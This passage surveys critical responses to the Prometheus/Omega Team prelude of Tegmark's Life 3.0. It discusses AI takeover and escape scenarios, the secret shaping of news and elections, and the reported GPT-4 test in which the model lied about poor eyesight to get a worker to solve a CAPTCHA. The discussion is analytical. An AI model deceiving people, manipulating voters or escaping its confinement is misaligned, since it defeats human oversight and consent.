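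The reviewer for Publishers Weekly wrote that Tegmark's call for strong controls on AI "sits awkwardly" beside his admission that controlling a superintelligence will be almost impossible. The two versions of the story contain the same tension, since the Omegas control Prometheus for years in the prelude and probably can't in chapter 4. The reviewer for the Times of London was more hopeful, and credited Tegmark with building a consensus that researchers should work on "digital chains" strong enough to hold such a machine.

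It is consistent to call a problem nearly impossible and still ask people to work on it, because a hard problem is a reason to start early. But in the story, the means of confining Prometheus has to be ready before the launch. If nobody can build it, the sensible conclusion is to leave Prometheus switched off, and Tegmark has none of the Omegas suggest this.

### Capitalism, experience and motives

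Reviewing the book for New Left Review, Leonardo Impett discusses the story at greater length than most critics do. He summarizes the plot from Mechanical Turk to the world state, calls it "Asimov-esque" after the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, and notes that Tegmark expects Prometheus to escape sooner or later. Impett complains that the book has more detail about the Milky Way than about how machine learning works, "never mind the role these systems play in global capitalism".

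This is less true of the prelude than of the rest of the book. The Omegas' companies undercut competitors, replace workers, hide their owners and pay off politicians, so Tegmark does describe how a company could turn AI into power. But he leaves out how AI companies depended on other people's work. Workers on MTurk had labeled the pictures in ImageNet, which researchers used to train many of the image-recognition systems of the 2010s. In the story, MTurk workers appear only as competitors whose jobs Prometheus takes in a weekend.

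Impett also doubts that a machine without a body could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter, both of which Tegmark includes in Prometheus' copy of the web. Language models have since learned far more from text than this objection implies. The objection is stronger against Prometheus' inventions, which depend on the results of experiments that nobody has done.

In Mind Matters' *How AI could run the world* (2018), a critic makes a similar point about the films. Mind Matters belongs to the Discovery Institute, an American organization best known for promoting intelligent design, and is generally skeptical that machines could think as people do. The critic says that Prometheus, unlike a human author, apparently doesn't need to experience life to understand it. In the story, it learns instead from films and reviews by people who have. This could be enough to predict what audiences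 like, as the Omegas find, but it is less clear that it would be enough to surprise them.

The same critic asks why Prometheus would want anything or have a plan, since being a powerful computing tool doesn't give it a reason to. In the prelude, Prometheus doesn't need a reason of its own, because the Omegas want to take over the world and give it the task of working out how, just as someone gives a chess program the task of finding a winning move. The escape does require Prometheus to have a goal, and Tegmark supplies one in chapter 4, where the Omegas tell it to help humanity flourish.

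The criticism quotes the story from Nautilus, which published it on its own in September 2017, about a month after the book came out. Anyone who read only that version would have missed Tegmark's explanation. But Tegmark doesn't say in the prelude how Prometheus came to have goals of its own, though the Omegas are afraid that those goals will change as it rewrites itself.

Mind Matters also mocks the Omegas' films about nuclear war and doubts that such "dogma-tainment" would be popular. But about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, when ABC broadcast it in 1983. A film with a message can therefore find a large audience, though that doesn't prove it changed many minds. The Omegas also spend their first year or so making entertainment that people want to watch for its own sake.

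### Whether the prelude has a happy ending

Readers disagree about whether the world at the end of the prelude is good. John Wyatt, a British doctor who writes about ethics and technology, called it a "highly positive scenario" in 2020 and linked it to the confidence of Silicon Valley. But in his summary, the company launches Prometheus onto the internet to make money, which is a serious mistake because confinement is the main difference between the prelude and the breakout version.

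SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, concludes that most people in the story are much better off, especially the poorest, but finds the concentration of corporate power troubling. It also concludes that Tegmark seems to agree with the Omegas' platform but not with their methods.

There is little evidence that Tegmark agrees with the platform. The Omega Team uses the seven slogans to weaken everyone else who has power, and a team with different aims might have chosen different slogans. The campaign against nuclear war is a better guide to his views, since his institute also works to reduce that risk.

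A student on a university course in spring 2024 was more worried. The student's *Reading response* argues that the Omegas' immense power is dangerous because they could make mistakes or misjudge what people need. The student expects serious conflict because the public knows nothing about Prometheus and has no say in how the team uses it. The student also complains that Tegmark ignores the long-term risks of one AI running the world. This is a fair criticism of the prelude, but chapter 4 of the book begins with those risks.

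These readings depend on how much weight a reader gives to consent. Readers who judge the ending by its effect on poverty and war will probably like it, but those who ask whether people agreed to it will notice that the public voted for candidates Prometheus had chosen, after watching news it had shaped. The voters' approval therefore can't settle whether the Omegas' rule is good for them.

### Use by researchers

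Researchers seem to have made little use of the story. Hanson is an exception, and treats it as an example of a sudden takeoff. Others who cite *Life 3.0* may do so for different reasons. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) studies how AI could concentrate wealth and power, which is also the prelude's subject. But he cites the book in a footnote for its range of scenarios, and remarks that some are far more optimistic than his own.

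Carvalho opens with a fictional takeover, but he takes it from an episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots*. Scientists accidentally create a superintelligent yogurt, which offers to solve America's problems in exchange for the state of Ohio. It gives the government a plan to pay off the national debt and warns that deviating from it will wreck the economy. The government deviates, the economy collapses, and the yogurt demands supreme power in return for a rescue. Carvalho suggests that the yogurt could stand for the people who will control AI rather than for the AI itself. On that reading, the yogurt has the same role as the Omegas.

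His own scenario starts with governments that are desperate for growth and afraid of falling behind other countries. They give AI companies separate laws and regulations, which helps them buy up energy, logistics and other industries. The companies grow close to the security services and become so important that they can threaten a country by cutting off its access to AI. Because governments support the companies openly, this scenario avoids the prelude's biggest practical problem, which is keeping the owners secret.

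Carvalho is also less hopeful about what happens to everyone else. He argues that elites have shared wealth partly because they needed workers and soldiers, and that AI and robots would remove this need. Elites would then have no reason to support a basic income. The Omegas have a reason to pay for community jobs while they need votes, but not once elections can no longer remove them. After that, billions of people depend on the goodwill of a team whose goal they don't know.

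Carvalho says the route he describes from economic to political power depends on how hard it is for other companies to catch up with the leaders, and he recommends stricter competition policy. The Omegas' quick profits in Tegmark's story likewise depend on having no rivals. Carvalho's paper therefore gives some support to the prelude's economic argument, but he argues from economic history and the features of AI and doesn't use the story as evidence.

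The story may have influenced research that doesn't cite it. *AI-Enabled Coups*, for instance, includes a scenario with a government program called Project Prometheus. But Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods in Greek myth, is an obvious namesake for a dangerous invention, so the name alone is weak evidence of influence.

### Rereading the story after ChatGPT

People who follow AI closely took a renewed interest in the story once chatbots became widely used. *AGI achieved internally* (Thompson, 2023) republishes most of the prelude with the names changed. Readers can choose OpenAI or Google DeepMind as the Omegas, with GPT-7 or Gemini 5, neither of which was on sale by 2026, as Prometheus. It also adds notes matching details of the plot to real events, though several of those events differ from the story in important ways.

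| Part of the story | Thompson's comparison | Difference from the story |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | A test of GPT-4 used TaskRabbit, another marketplace for paid tasks | GPT-4 was the customer, not the worker |
| Pandora's Box | GPT-4's data-analysis tool ran in a virtual machine with 16 processor cores | The tool could run many kinds of program, while each box does one task |
| No internet connection | GPT-4 and other models could use the web | The Omegas never connect Prometheus |
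| Animated series | Microsoft and Fable Studios generated episodes of *The Flintstones* and *South Park* | Both imitated existing shows |
| Versions in other languages | The company ElevenLabs launched AI dubbing | The dubbing changed voices, while Prometheus also changes mouth movements and gestures |

The TaskRabbit test is closer to chapter 4 than to the prelude. GPT-4 asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA and, when the worker asked whether it was a robot, pretended to have poor eyesight. It used a person to get past a barrier, as Prometheus does with Steve, though on a tiny scale and in a test that researchers had set up.

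Thompson also objects that GPT-4 was already general in 2023, whereas Prometheus excels at designing AI before it can do much else. Real models could chat, write stories and pass exams well before they could do much AI research on their own. This made a secret like the Omegas' harder to keep, because hundreds of millions of people could see roughly what AI could do before it was good at improving itself.

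Thompson mistakenly writes in a note that Tegmark published the story just before Google announced the transformer. Google's paper came first, though Tegmark could hardly have known how important the transformer would become.

*Review of Max Tegmark's 'Life 3.0'* (Johnson, 2026) is by a technical writer who read the book for an online book club. Johnson compares the Omegas' story with the takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In both, he writes, power grows along a subtle economic path that people wouldn't expect. He likens this to a famous move by the program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Human experts didn't see the purpose of the move at first.

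The comparison suits the breakout version better than the prelude. People in the prelude can't see the plan mainly because the Omegas hide who owns what, so a leaked list of owners would reveal much of it. Everyone could see AlphaGo's move, and no leak would have explained it. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a different ending, in which superintelligence kills everyone, while Tegmark leaves the Omegas in charge of a world that is richer and more peaceful by most measures.

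Johnson finds the book as a whole more like science fiction than like current discussions of AI, which he says are more about lost jobs, computer security and military uses. That description fits the chapter on harvesting energy from black holes better than the prelude, where the first thing Prometheus does after improving itself is take people's jobs. Johnson also doubts that the principles researchers agreed on at a conference Tegmark helped organize can steer AI, because companies and countries are competing to build the best system, a pressure the Omegas don't face once they have launched.

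### Tegmark's later statements

Tegmark's best-known statements since 2017 are about controlling AI and don't mention the Omegas. In March 2023 his institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May 2025 he said that his own calculations gave a 90% probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He compared this with the physicist Arthur Compton's work before the first nuclear test in 1945, when the American government wanted to be sure the bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Tegmark urged AI companies to make similar calculations before releasing all-powerful systems.

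The comparison is useful for putting the burden of proof on the builders. But the 90% figure is much less solid than Compton's result. Physicists could work out how nuclear reactions behave in air from measurements and known laws. No comparable laws describe how a superintelligence would behave, so any such figure depends heavily on its assumptions.

Later in 2025, the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement goes further than the book, in which Tegmark mostly asked for research and discussion. It also largely removes the tension that Publishers Weekly had noticed, because if control is close to impossible, a ban makes more sense than a plan to build the machine and control it.

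The Omegas would fail both of the statement's conditions, because they consult neither other scientists nor the public. Their excuse is that somebody less idealistic would otherwise build the AI first, which would no longer hold if everyone obeyed a ban. But the Omegas are the kind of team that would break one. To stop them, inspectors would have to find out what the computers in their server room were for, and most of their own colleagues don't know that.
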